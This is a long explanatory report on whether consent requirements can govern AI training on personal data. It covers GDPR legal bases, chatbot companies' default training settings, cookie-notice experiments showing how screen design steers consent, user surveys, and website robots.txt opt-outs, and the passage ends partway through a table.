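# Consent to AI training on personal data when screen design shapes the answer

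## How personal data reach AI training, and when the law asks for consent

Developers train AI chatbots on very large collections of text, images and recordings, much of which concerns identifiable people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets the conditions under which an organisation may use information about a person. Many countries have since passed laws modelled on it. One way for an organisation to meet the GDPR's conditions is to get the person's consent.

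Requiring consent for AI training is appealing because people who do not want their conversations or photographs in a training set could decline. But the company that wants a yes normally designs the screen that asks for it. The company picks the wording, the order and colour of the buttons, and the setting that applies if the person does nothing. In field experiments on cookie notices, the pop-ups in which websites ask permission to track visitors, such changes moved the share of people who agreed from almost none to most. Whether a legal requirement of consent can govern AI training when the company asking also designs the question depends partly on where the data come from, because a company can ask its own users far more easily than a stranger whose name it found on a web page.

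### What training does with personal data

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is one whose behaviour depends on a huge quantity of adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers. In simple terms, the developer collects text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program predicts the next token in a passage, compares its prediction with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that a similar prediction would be more accurate next time. Meta says it trains its own models on trillions of tokens.

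Later rounds of training use examples of good answers and people's judgements of answers, and real conversations are useful for this. Google says in the questions and answers published with its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (updated May 2026) that human reviewers read a subset of chats with its chatbot Gemini, rate the replies and suggest better ones.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can drink alcohol with a newly prescribed medicine, and mentions her age and her village. If the developer keeps the exchange for training, it becomes one passage among an enormous number, and the developer does not build a file on her inside the model. This is broadly the account in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, a help page from Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. According to the page, models learn general patterns and do not go back to the original data after training.

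King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a study of six American developers' privacy policies, note that models can memorise personal data and reproduce them, either by accident or because an attacker has extracted them. Developers take some precautions. Anthropic, for example, says that it detaches chats from the user's ID before using them and filters or obscures sensitive data. King and colleagues doubt that removing identifiers is enough, since the details of a conversation can still identify someone.

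The woman also cannot easily withdraw data she has already shared. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, switching the setting off keeps new chats and stored older ones out of future training. Her data stay in models Anthropic has already trained and in any training run already under way.

### Three sources of training data

**Conversations with a chatbot** include whatever a person types and, depending on the company, uploaded files, images and voice recordings. King and colleagues argue that people disclose more in a chat than in a search box, and that the surrounding conversation often reveals more than the fact alone. They contrast knowing that someone has HIV with knowing that the person contracted it through intravenous drug use. The developer controls the chat window, so it can easily ask the user a question there. It has no similar way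 to reach the friends, patients or colleagues the user writes about.

**Data held by a platform** are the posts, photographs, searches and clicks that a company has because people use its other services. Meta trains on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. For an earlier version of its Copilot chatbot, Microsoft listed search and news data from Bing and MSN, and people's interactions with advertisements. A platform could show its account holders a consent screen too, though many joined years ago for reasons unrelated to AI. Posts are also often about other people. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, reported in November 2025 that Meta may use information about someone who has no Meta account if it appears in another person's public post, for instance in a photo caption.

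**Web pages** are collected by crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy what they find. Five of the six companies in King and colleagues' study acknowledged training on publicly available web data. Anthropic says it does not set out to gather personal data this way, but that much of what is on the internet relates to people. Consent is hardest to get for this source because the developer usually has no account relationship with the people on those pages and no screen on which to ask them. Some developers also license datasets from other companies, in which case consent depends on whether the supplier asked the people in the data.

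### Consent as one legal basis among six

The GDPR covers all three sources, including public web pages. It is broader than the California Consumer Privacy Act, which excludes most publicly available information and is the main standard used in King and colleagues' study.

Under the GDPR, *personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A forum post under a pseudonym counts if someone could work out who wrote it. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a consumer chatbot, the controller is normally the developer. But when a business buys access to Claude, Anthropic treats the business as the controller and itself as a *processor*, which handles the data on the business's behalf.

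A controller needs a *legal basis* for each use, and Article 6 offers six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interest of the controller or a third party. One is enough. So the GDPR does not require consent for every use of personal data, and a company that trains a model without asking has not, for that reason alone, broken the law. (Health data and some other sensitive categories need a further justification under Article 9, where explicit consent is one option among several.)

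The two legal bases that matter most for AI training are consent and legitimate interest. *Consent* is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement, expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act. *Legitimate interest* requires no agreement, but the controller must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh that interest. The person may then use the *right to object* under Article 21.

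In everyday language, *opt-in* means that the company uses no data until the person agrees, and *opt-out* means that it uses the data until the person refuses. The *default* is the setting that applies if the person does nothing, so the company uses the data by default only under opt-out.

A single product can rely on both legal bases. Google tells users in the EU and the UK that it relies on legitimate interests when it uses Gemini chats to improve its models, but on consent when it uses audio and recordings from Gemini Live, the app's spoken mode. It trains on the recordings only if the user turns on a setting for them, while it trains on typed chats and transcripts of spoken ones whenever the Keep Activity setting is on. A user who saw the two settings would have little reason to suspect that they have different legal bases.

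Companies rely on legitimate interest more often than on consent. Every company in King and colleagues' study that referred to the GDPR claimed legitimate interest as its basis for collecting data. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta likewise offered EU users a chance to object to training on their public posts. A consent requirement for AI training would therefore change what most of these companies do. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, was still under negotiation in December 2026.

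### What the main chatbots do by default

King and colleagues compared Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They gathered 28 documents: each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, and the sub-policies and help pages linked from it or from the chatbot. Team members coded the documents by hand for what each company collects, what it trains on and how users can refuse, and a second member checked each coding.

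King and colleagues concluded that all six companies trained on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the rest. Its written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chat window of its chatbot, Nova, that Amazon might keep users' interactions to improve its AI models. A study of policies can establish only what companies state, and the researchers complain that the statements were vague and scattered, with six documents to read for OpenAI alone.

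The companies typically left business customers' data out of training unless the organisation opted in. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get by default a protection that ordinary users have to look for and may not be offered. The practice also suggests that excluding data by default is commercially workable for at least some customers.

The finding that all six train by default is no longer fully accurate. In August 2026 Microsoft began moving people to an updated Copilot app. Microsoft states that it does not use prompts, responses or file contents from personal accounts in the new app to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which such products run. Consistent with this, its list of privacy controls for the app contained no training switch as of late October. The change reached users gradually, in a transition that began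 the week of Bishop's (2026) report, *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*. Anyone still on the earlier app is covered by Microsoft's older terms, under which it trains on the chats of signed-in adults unless they opt out or are in one of six exempt countries, which include Brazil and South Korea.

Anthropic moved in the other direction. Until September 2025 it trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the new arrangement as a choice. New users select a preference when they sign up, and existing users, who were shown a pop-up, had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, instead described a move from opt-in to opt-out, and Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train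 AI* reported that Anthropic had enabled the setting by default. Anthropic's account is compatible with these if the switch was already set to yes when users first saw it, which lawyers and designers call *pre-selection*. Users still have to act, but the easiest action leaves the switch at yes.

OpenAI's default has not changed since King and colleagues examined it. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, as of early November 2026, data sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business, education and developer services. The setting is labelled "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues object to this wording because they think it plays on users' guilt by presenting the company's interest as a public good.

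Google stated in March 2025 that Gemini's activity setting was on by default for adults, while under-18s could choose to turn it on. In its May 2026 questions and answers, Google explains what the setting, now called Keep Activity, does, but not whether it is on by default. BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* reports that Google, too, keeps Gemini data in business-managed accounts out of training by default.

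| Chatbot, personal accounts | Are chats used for training by default? | How a person can refuse | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Gemini | Yes, for adults | Turn off Keep Activity | Default: Google, March 2025. Switch: Google, May 2026 |
| Claude | Yes | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models" | Default: Wheeler, August 2025. Switch: Anthropic, August 2026 |
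| Copilot, updated app | No, for foundation models | No refusal needed | Microsoft, September 2026 |
| Copilot, earlier app | Yes | Opt out in settings | Microsoft, August 2026 |
| Meta AI | Yes | No opt-out, according to PolitiFact | Use: Meta, March 2026. Opt-out: PolitiFact, November 2025 |
| Nova | Apparently yes | Not specified | King and colleagues, May 2025 |

The consequences of refusing vary by service. A ChatGPT user can switch training off and keep the chat history. A Gemini user who turns off Keep Activity loses the record of future chats and the connection to some other apps, including Google Workspace. Some chats may still be used for training after a user opts out. If the user rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may train on that conversation. Anthropic may also train the models its safeguards team works with on chats that its safety systems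 have flagged.

King and colleagues recommend that policymakers require opt-in for model training. Moving the switch to off would meet only part of the GDPR's definition, under which consent must be:

- freely given, so that the person has a real choice;
- specific to a stated purpose;
- informed, so that the person knows who wants the data and what for;
- unambiguous, expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative act.

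## What experiments on cookie notices measured

Screen design can affect all four of these conditions, and most measurements of the effect come from cookie notices. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that an advertising company can recognise the browser on other sites. EU law requires consent for cookies that a site does not strictly need, so websites ask millions of people much the same question. Researchers can show different versions of the question to different visitors and count the answers.

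### Three experiments on a German shopping site

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large field study of cookie notices, which covered 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site between November 2018 and March 2019. Most visitors came from a search engine, looking for product information or reviews, and 78% used a phone or tablet. Software on the site showed the versions of the notice in rotation, so the groups should have differed only in the notice they saw, and the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to its design. The site's privacy policy described the study. Visitors who hadn't read the policy learned of the study only when a survey invitation replaced the notice, either after they clicked or after 30 seconds.

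The first experiment, with 14,135 visitors, varied the position of a plain notice with "Accept" and "Decline" buttons. When the notice was in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors clicked on it, compared with 2.9% when it was a thin bar across the top. Both figures include refusals as well as acceptances. Utz and colleagues think the corner box got more clicks because it covered text that people had come to read, while the bar mostly covered the site's header. A site has a reason to put the notice in the way if it needs a click before it can use cookies, and to put it where few people look if it treats silence as agreement.

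The second experiment used nine versions of the notice, all in the bottom-left corner, and showed each to about 4,044 people. The simplest version told visitors about cookies and gave them no choice. The others used four designs: a single "Accept" button, "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, tick boxes for categories of use such as analytics and marketing, and tick boxes for individual services such as YouTube. Both tick-box designs had a "Submit" button. Each of the four designs had a plain version and a steered version, in which the researchers highlighted "Accept" or ticked all the boxes in advance.

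Steering had a strong effect, which the researchers report as a Cramér's V of 0.50. Cramér's V measures how closely two sets of categories go together, here the form of the notice and the visitor's response:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

In this formula, n is the number of people, and m is one less than the number of forms or the number of possible responses, whichever is smaller. χ² (chi-squared) adds up how far the actual counts are from those expected if the form of the notice made no difference. V is 0 when people respond in the same proportions to every form, and 1 when the form completely determines the response. In the first experiment, V was 0.31 for position.

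The 0.50 combines two kinds of steering, highlighting a button and ticking boxes in advance. Highlighting the button on the accept-only notice raised the share of users who clicked it from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktop. Ticking the boxes in advance had a much larger effect. The formula gives a V of about 0.84 when applied to the category notice alone, counting only people who accepted or refused everything.

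More people accepted than refused even when the notice had two equal buttons. In *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) report that acceptance in the German data was 72% with plain buttons and 79% with "Accept" highlighted. These must be shares of the people who clicked, because even on mobile devices only about 55% of visitors clicked anything on a two-button notice.

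The third experiment tested wording on 32,225 visitors. The notice mentioned either the site's use of cookies or its collection of "your data", and came with or without a link to the privacy policy. Slightly more people made a choice when the notice mentioned cookies (V = 0.08), and the link had no significant effect on whether people made a choice. The test used the category notice with empty boxes, where no more than 0.1% of visitors accepted everything under any wording, so it could hardly show whether wording deters people who would otherwise accept.

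### The consent rate depends on who is counted

Among visitors who accepted or refused everything on the category notice, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were already ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Both percentages leave out most people who saw the notice, because most left or kept reading without submitting an answer, and they also appear to leave out the few who accepted only some categories.

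With ticked boxes, 1,380 people submitted a full yes or a full no, and 1,153 of them (83.55%) gave a full yes. That is about 29% of the roughly 4,044 people who saw that version. With empty boxes, two of 1,239 people (0.16%) gave a full yes, or about 0.05% of those who saw that version.

| Category notice | Boxes already ticked | Boxes empty |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who saw it (average per version) | 4,044 | 4,044 |
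| Accepted everything | 1,153 | 2 |
| Refused everything | 227 | 1,237 |
| Consent rate among these answers | 83.55% | 0.16% |
| Consent rate among all who saw it | About 29% | About 0.05% |

The difference is very large on either count. But someone who reads only the 83.55% might think that most visitors agreed to cookies, when most had not answered at all. Only 6.9% of visitors unticked any category on the pre-ticked notice, so a site that treated silence as agreement could claim that 93% had agreed to everything.

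Roughly three in ten visitors in each group pressed "Submit" without changing any boxes. About 1,150 left every box ticked, which the site recorded as a yes, and about 1,240 left every box empty, which it recorded as a no. Among visitors who changed every box, 227 unticked them all to refuse and two ticked them all to accept.

The 0.16% does not measure how many people are willing to have cookies, since most people who answered the plain two-button notice on the same site in the same weeks accepted. Accepting took one click on that notice. On the notice with empty boxes, accepting took several clicks and refusing took one. Utz and colleagues suggest that people who are fairly relaxed about cookies will not make an effort to allow them. They also suggest that the list of actual uses may have made visitors trust the site less. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

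To check the result elsewhere, the researchers obtained records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies cookie notices to websites. The records covered about three million decisions on 2,000 sites in February 2019. Among people who made a decision, 98.84% accepted when boxes were pre-ticked and 5.59% when none were. This was not a randomised experiment, so the two groups of sites may have differed in other ways. Some site owners had also locked certain boxes, which could reduce the number of clicks visitors had to make. Even so, the gap was more than 90 percentage points across many sites, so the German shop is unlikely to have been an exception.

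Non-response is common on other sites too. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Advance Metrics in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the notice, 25.4% accepted everything and 5.3% rejected everything. The acceptance rate was therefore about 25% among everyone who saw the notice, but about 83% among those who either accepted or rejected everything.

Visitors to the shopping site were unlikely to think hard about the question. Before the study, about 85% of them stayed for less than ten seconds, and the site's owner had asked the researchers not to block the page with a notice. Many of the 4,044 visitors probably left before reading it. The 29% would probably have been higher on a service that people use for longer, or on one that makes them answer before they continue. The site had no user accounts, and Utz and colleagues think its visitors were more willing than most people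 to refuse.

### Taking "reject all" off the first page

Besides pre-ticking boxes, cookie notices can steer people by making it harder to refuse than to accept. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined notices on 680 popular British websites and found that only 12.6% had a "reject all" button that took no more clicks to reach than "accept all". The others put the button on a second page or didn't have one. Researchers use the terms "deceptive design patterns" and "dark patterns" for designs like these, which steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make.

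Nouwens and colleagues recruited 40 people in the United States and gave them a browser extension that showed a consent pop-up on roughly every fourth page during their normal browsing. The extension used eight designs, normally showing each person every design four times, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across designs.

Removing "reject all" from the first page of the notice raised acceptance by 22 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the website and by 23 for banners that did not. Blocking the website made no difference to the answers people gave, but they ignored banners more than three times as often as pop-ups. Adding more detailed options to the first page lowered acceptance by 9 points for a list of purposes, 20 for a list of companies and 12 for both. But people consented to a particular selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers, and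 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page.

Forty people is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point effect runs from 15 to 29 points. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues expected them to understand consent pop-ups better than the average user. If so, the design might influence other people more.

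The effect has since appeared in larger experiments. In 2022 Bielova and colleagues, working with the French data protection authority, asked 3,947 people in France to look up product details on mock shopping sites. Participants had to answer the cookie notice before continuing. When "accept all" and "decline all" were equally prominent, 17% of all participants refused or customised their choice, compared with 4% when declining required a second page.

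*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) tested cookie notices under conditions closer to real use. Its 563 American participants installed a browser extension that chose among six notice designs at random, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. The extension passed each answer on to the website wherever it could, so the choice had consequences. Hiding "reject all" cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. Full acceptance rose by only 8 and 5 points respectively, because some people accepted a few categories or closed the notice instead.

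| Study | Refusals with "reject all" on the first page | Refusals without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues, 40 people | 45% | 23% |
| Bielova and colleagues, including customised choices | 17% | 4% |
| Farronato and colleagues, assigned sites | 24% | About 6% |
| Farronato and colleagues, ordinary browsing | 14% | About 5% |

Hiding the reject button cut refusals by about half in the smallest study and by between two thirds and three quarters in the others. The falls differ much more in percentage points, partly because the studies started from such different levels of refusal. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on privacy regulation, put the resulting rise in consent at 20 to 30 percentage points. The two newer experiments suggest a smaller rise, of 13 points in France and 5 to 8 in the United States, where fewer people refused to begin with.

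Hiding a button can also reduce acceptance. When Farronato and colleagues hid "accept all" and left "reject all" on the first page, acceptance fell by 46 points on assigned sites and 43 in ordinary browsing. Many people did not look for the missing button, and in ordinary browsing most of the change came from people closing the notice.

An earlier experiment by Graßl and colleagues, *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (posted online in 2025), found no significant effect from hiding the refusal option. Participants saw eight invented news sites whose cookie notices used different combinations of steering. According to Bielova and colleagues, the 228 British participants accepted the steered notices 94% of the time. With so few refusals, a further effect would have been hard to detect.

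The largest dataset shows the same pattern, but with far more refusals. Jha, Trevisan and colleagues analysed more than 20 million interactions with notices from a single supplier in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2025). Over 60% of users refused when they could do so in one click, but about 90% accepted when refusing took more than one. The study was observational and the design varied by country, so differences between populations may explain part of the gap.

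The effect of hiding the refusal option is much more consistent across studies than the share of people who consent when accepting and refusing are presented equally. That share was 83% in the French experiment, 61% to 65% in the American one and below 40% in Jha and colleagues' data. *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty, 2026) similarly finds that deceptive design in general consistently changes behaviour, but that the size of the effect varies widely. A consent rate from one site is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another, and people may also treat AI training differently from cookies.

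### Colour, order and wording

In recent experiments, making the "accept" button more attractive had little effect on acceptance. In France, 18% of participants refused or customised when "accept" was highlighted and 17% did when the buttons looked alike, with no detectable difference between the two. Farronato and colleagues found that listing "accept all" first, or greying out the alternatives, raised acceptance by less than 4 points. Bielova and colleagues think people are already so used to accepting that highlighting the button adds nothing. Half of the participants who accepted told them they did so out of habit.

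Designs that favoured refusal had much larger effects in the same study. Highlighting "decline" instead of "accept" doubled the share who refused or customised, to 34%. Traffic-light colours and familiar warning symbols raised it to 38%. Changing the labels to "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", while leaving the colours alone, raised it the most, to 47%.

That last result makes the small effect of wording in the German study harder to interpret. *SoK* also concluded that most text changes make no significant difference, except for button labels that present the choice as a gain or a loss. The French labels did this by stating a consequence on the button, where people had to look to answer, whereas the German experiment changed a phrase in the text above the boxes. It seems safer to conclude that people skip the explanatory text than that wording has no influence.

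Bielova and colleagues also tested whether a design affects later choices. Each participant saw the same design on two sites and then a neutral notice on a third. Of those who had seen only neutral notices, 19% refused or customised on the third site. The share was 10% after two notices with no "decline" button on the first page, and 36% after two that mentioned tracking. The three visits took place within a few minutes, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts. Farronato and colleagues found no sign of such carry-over in their pilot tests. If it does occur, a person's answer to a fair screen depends partly on the unfair ones they have just seen.

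### What people thought they were choosing

In the German study, 110 visitors filled in the survey, of whom 61 had clicked on the notice. They could give more than one reason for clicking. Forty-four said the notice was distracting them from the website, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, 13 clicked out of habit and only 11 wanted to protect their privacy. The survey also asked what would happen after a click on "Decline". Of the 94 people who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the site and 12 expected no effect. Both groups were wrong about this site, which respected the choice and let people read on. So few visitors volunteered for the survey that the proportions are only a rough guide, but the answers show that some people thought declining meant giving up access to the site.

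People are similarly confused about what closing the notice does. In the American experiment, 52.2% of participants believed that clicking the "X" meant refusing cookies, and 21.7% believed it meant accepting them. American websites usually keep collecting data when a user closes the notice. In ordinary browsing, 22% of responses to a neutral notice were to close it, so the default often applied to people who thought they had refused.

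Farronato and colleagues concluded that, if every site must ask separately, the best notice for users would show all the options and treat closing it as acceptance, because most participants who made a choice accepted. They estimated the value of each arrangement from people's choices, their beliefs about closing the notice and the time they spent on it. The model leaves out any effect that one person's data may have on others. A single browser setting did much better than any notice, mainly because it saved people from answering repeatedly, which took an average of about seven seconds each time.

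Some people who answered every pop-up were still unhappy with the result. Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their answers and asked whether it matched their ideal settings. Eleven disagreed to some degree. Participants whose answers fell short of their ideal most often blamed the interface, saying that the pop-ups got in the way, came too often or seemed to force them to accept.

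In the French survey, 31% of participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, nearly twice the share who had refused or customised on the neutral notice. Satisfaction with the choice was 54% among people who saw the neutral notice, 44% where declining took a second page and 64% where the buttons mentioned tracking. Bielova and colleagues take this as a sign that the designs favouring refusal brought people's choices closer to their preferences. But the labels about tracking may have pressured people as well as informed them, and participants who saw those labels were less likely to think the notice had their interests in mind. Participants also took the survey after seeing the notices, which may have influenced the preferences the researchers used to judge the designs.

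## What is known about people's choices on AI training

Researchers do not appear to have published any randomised test of a real consent screen for AI training. The available evidence comes from surveys, a laboratory game and the settings of several million websites. Cookie experiments can help to interpret this evidence, but someone deciding about AI training differs from a visitor to a shopping site. They have an account, give one answer that applies for a long time, probably value the service, and may have typed intimate things into it.

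### How the choice differs from a cookie notice

Most visitors to the German shop never answered the cookie notice, which limited how many of them its design could affect. A company can make account holders answer before they continue, as Anthropic did with existing users in 2025, so a switch already set to yes reaches all of them. Account holders may look at the screen more carefully than passing visitors because they plan to stay. Even so, design probably has a larger effect on the share of all users who agree when those users have accounts. The effect should be largest when the company shows no screen and leaves the switch in a settings menu, because the default then applies to everyone who never opens the menu.

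The effect of screen design should be weaker when people make only one lasting choice. Half of the people who accepted in the French cookie experiment said they did so out of habit, and nobody has answered hundreds of screens about AI training. But a screen that looks like a cookie notice may trigger the same habit. A careless answer also lasts longer, because a training switch stays at yes until the user changes it, while someone who accepts cookies by mistake on one site can refuse them on the next.

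More intimate data should make people more willing to refuse and harder for screen design to sway, if they think about the data when they answer. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered it more sensitive than emails, social media posts or their religious and political views, but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. However, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which users rarely shared identifying details or information about their health, lifestyle or beliefs. That finding fits poorly with King and colleagues' argument that people disclose more in a chat than in a search box.

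How a company describes the risk may also affect the answer. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people choose between standard and AI-personalised products, and varied what they knew about the chance of a data leak. People were less willing to choose personalisation when the chance of a leak was ambiguous, but not when it was known. The chance that a model will repeat something from a particular chat is hard to quantify. A screen that mentioned this risk might therefore put people off, so a company that wants people to agree has a reason to leave it out.

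People who value a product are probably more likely to accept, especially if they fear losing part of it. Some visitors to the German shop wrongly believed they would lose access if they declined cookies, and Gemini users who turn off Keep Activity do lose the record of future chats. Respondents to the survey on privacy norms said they were unwilling to exchange personal data for premium or personalised features. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and people who already depend on a feature may answer differently.

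The designer therefore has more influence when people have an account and value the product, and less when they make a single choice about intimate data. The intimacy of the data can protect people only if they know the company may train on it.

### What users know about training

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* suggests, based on earlier research, that many people don't know developers can train on their chats, and may also be unaware that some chatbots let them opt out. People who don't know about the opt-out setting haven't made a decision about it, whether it is on or off.

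According to *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), users who do know about training worry mainly that human reviewers will read what they typed and that the model will memorise details and disclose them to others. One user of Bard (now Gemini) warned others against entering private information and recalled Google's notice that human reviewers processed conversations. Other users pointed out that ChatGPT had no similar warning. These individual comments do not show how many people knew about human review, but they suggest that a plain statement in the product can reach at least some users.

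Knowing about training does not help people who have no way to refuse. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes "reluctant data contributors", people who would withdraw their data from training sets if they had enough information and were asked. One interviewee, Maddie, realised that her public research blogs had become training data and felt she had no say. Another, Sabrina, objected to her continued work in an online community being treated as consent, since her only alternative was to leave. Interviews cannot show how common this reluctance is.

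### What people say they want

The best-known figure on people's wishes comes from a survey that noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, commissioned from the Gallup Institute in June 2025. Meta had recently begun training AI on its European users' public posts, and noyb disputes that the law allows this without consent. According to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 7% of respondents wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training, 66% did not, and 27% did not care.

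Gallup questioned 1,000 people in Germany who used Facebook or Instagram at least once a month, a sample that noyb (2025) describes as representative. Since 53% used Facebook every day, these were mostly regular account holders, the group a training-consent screen would address. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 7% would be less than two percentage points either way.

The survey's wording matters more than its sampling error, because it measured whether people wanted the training, whereas people facing a consent screen choose whether to allow it. Many people allow things they have no wish for, and the 27% who did not care could easily click yes. If all of them accepted on a real screen and everyone else followed their stated wish, the consent rate would be 34%. If they all refused, it would be 7%. The screen's design could move the result anywhere in that range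 without changing anyone's mind.

noyb also had a use for a low figure. Whether Meta may rely on legitimate interest depends partly on what users reasonably expect, and noyb had already sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. This does not make the survey wrong, but respondents answered soon after a public controversy, and the question put no benefit of training on the other side.

About 60% of respondents did not recall Meta's notice. Among Instagram users, 40% remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Recall was much lower among people aged 16 to 30, at 21%, than among those over 60, at 48%. noyb concludes that fewer than half of users saw a warning, but the answers don't establish this, because people forget notices they have seen. Still, 27% had not heard of Meta's plans from any source, despite wide press coverage. A smaller company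 changing its terms would probably get much less attention.

Other research finds less hostility to training. For *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg gave 157 people short descriptions of research projects in which participants would talk to a chatbot. Each person rated 12 of the 864 descriptions, which varied in seven respects, including the sensitivity of the topic, how long the researchers would keep the data and whether they would train models on them. People were more willing to take part when the description included model training, which surprised the authors. Anonymising the data and asking for explicit consent also raised willingness, while keeping the data for longer or sharing them more widely lowered it.

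The two results are compatible. Alzughbi and colleagues described a research project that people could choose to join, knowing beforehand how their data would be used, whereas Meta announced a new use for posts that people had shared over many years. Alzughbi and colleagues' participants had also already volunteered for one study, so they may have been more favourable to research than most people. Opposition to training seems to depend on who wants the data, what for and whether they asked first, and a single figure for "support for AI training" would not show these differences.

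### What people did when researchers asked

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, came closest to testing consent to training itself. Their participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither player gets anything unless the other accepts. Someone who rejects an unfair offer therefore gives up money to punish the unfairness. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI for future participants.

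In the first experiment, Treiman and colleagues varied whether participants could opt in to training and whether they could read about how their data would train the AI. Most participants opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, the researchers compared a brief explanation with a detailed one and found similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

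People thus often agreed without knowing much about what they were agreeing to. The difference in play between readers and non-readers is harder to interpret. The researchers decided who had the option to read, but participants decided whether to use it, and people who bother to read may also care more about fairness. In five earlier experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, the team simply told some players that their decisions would teach an AI. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, those players were consistently more likely to seek a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. This makes it more plausible that the information itself changes behaviour once people take it in.

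Most participants opted in, but this does not show that most chatbot users would. Decisions about a few dollars in a game reveal far less about a person than a year of conversations do, and participants may trust academic researchers more than they would trust a company. Treiman and colleagues studied how consent and information affect behaviour. They did not vary the default or the buttons, so their experiments do not show how much the screen design influenced the decision to opt in.

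Companies rarely publish figures on people's choices about AI training, but Amazon has given one for a related setting. Until 28 March 2025, some owners of its Echo smart speakers could turn on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which kept the audio of their commands on the device. The Star's *Amazon ends little-used privacy feature that let Echo users opt out* (2025) reported the setting's withdrawal. According to the American television station KIRO 7, Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had turned it on.

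The figure is a poor guide to how many people would refuse AI training. The setting controlled where Amazon processed recordings, not whether it trained on them. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that the setting worked on only three Echo models, for users in the United States with English settings. If Amazon calculated the figure from all Echo customers, it included many who could not have used the setting. Amazon also gave the number while explaining why it was removing the option. The figure still suggests that few people look for a protective setting that is off by default.

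### Website owners and delegated consent

Much larger datasets are available for websites. Under EU copyright law, a developer may copy lawfully accessible material for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use in machine-readable form. The reservation is usually a line in robots.txt, a text file containing a website's instructions for crawlers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, collected these files from 3,445,751 websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, and worked out who had written the line.

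A website owner who opts out of AI training reserves rights in the site's content, which is different from refusing consent under the GDPR to the use of information about oneself. The owner may not hold the rights in everything on the site, and many of the people it mentions have no say in the opt-out. But owners face a similar practical problem, since they have to find out that a setting exists and decide whether to change it.

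About 1.3% of the sites (45,837) had an opt-out. To find out where the opt-outs came from, Lawenda compared each file with the templates of companies that host websites or supply website software. Some of these companies include the opt-out by default, and others let the owner turn it on.

| Company and service | How the opt-out starts | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish online shops | Active by default | 95.2% |
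| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops | Active by default | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare, ready-made robots.txt file | Owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, website builder | Owner switches it on | 0.19% |

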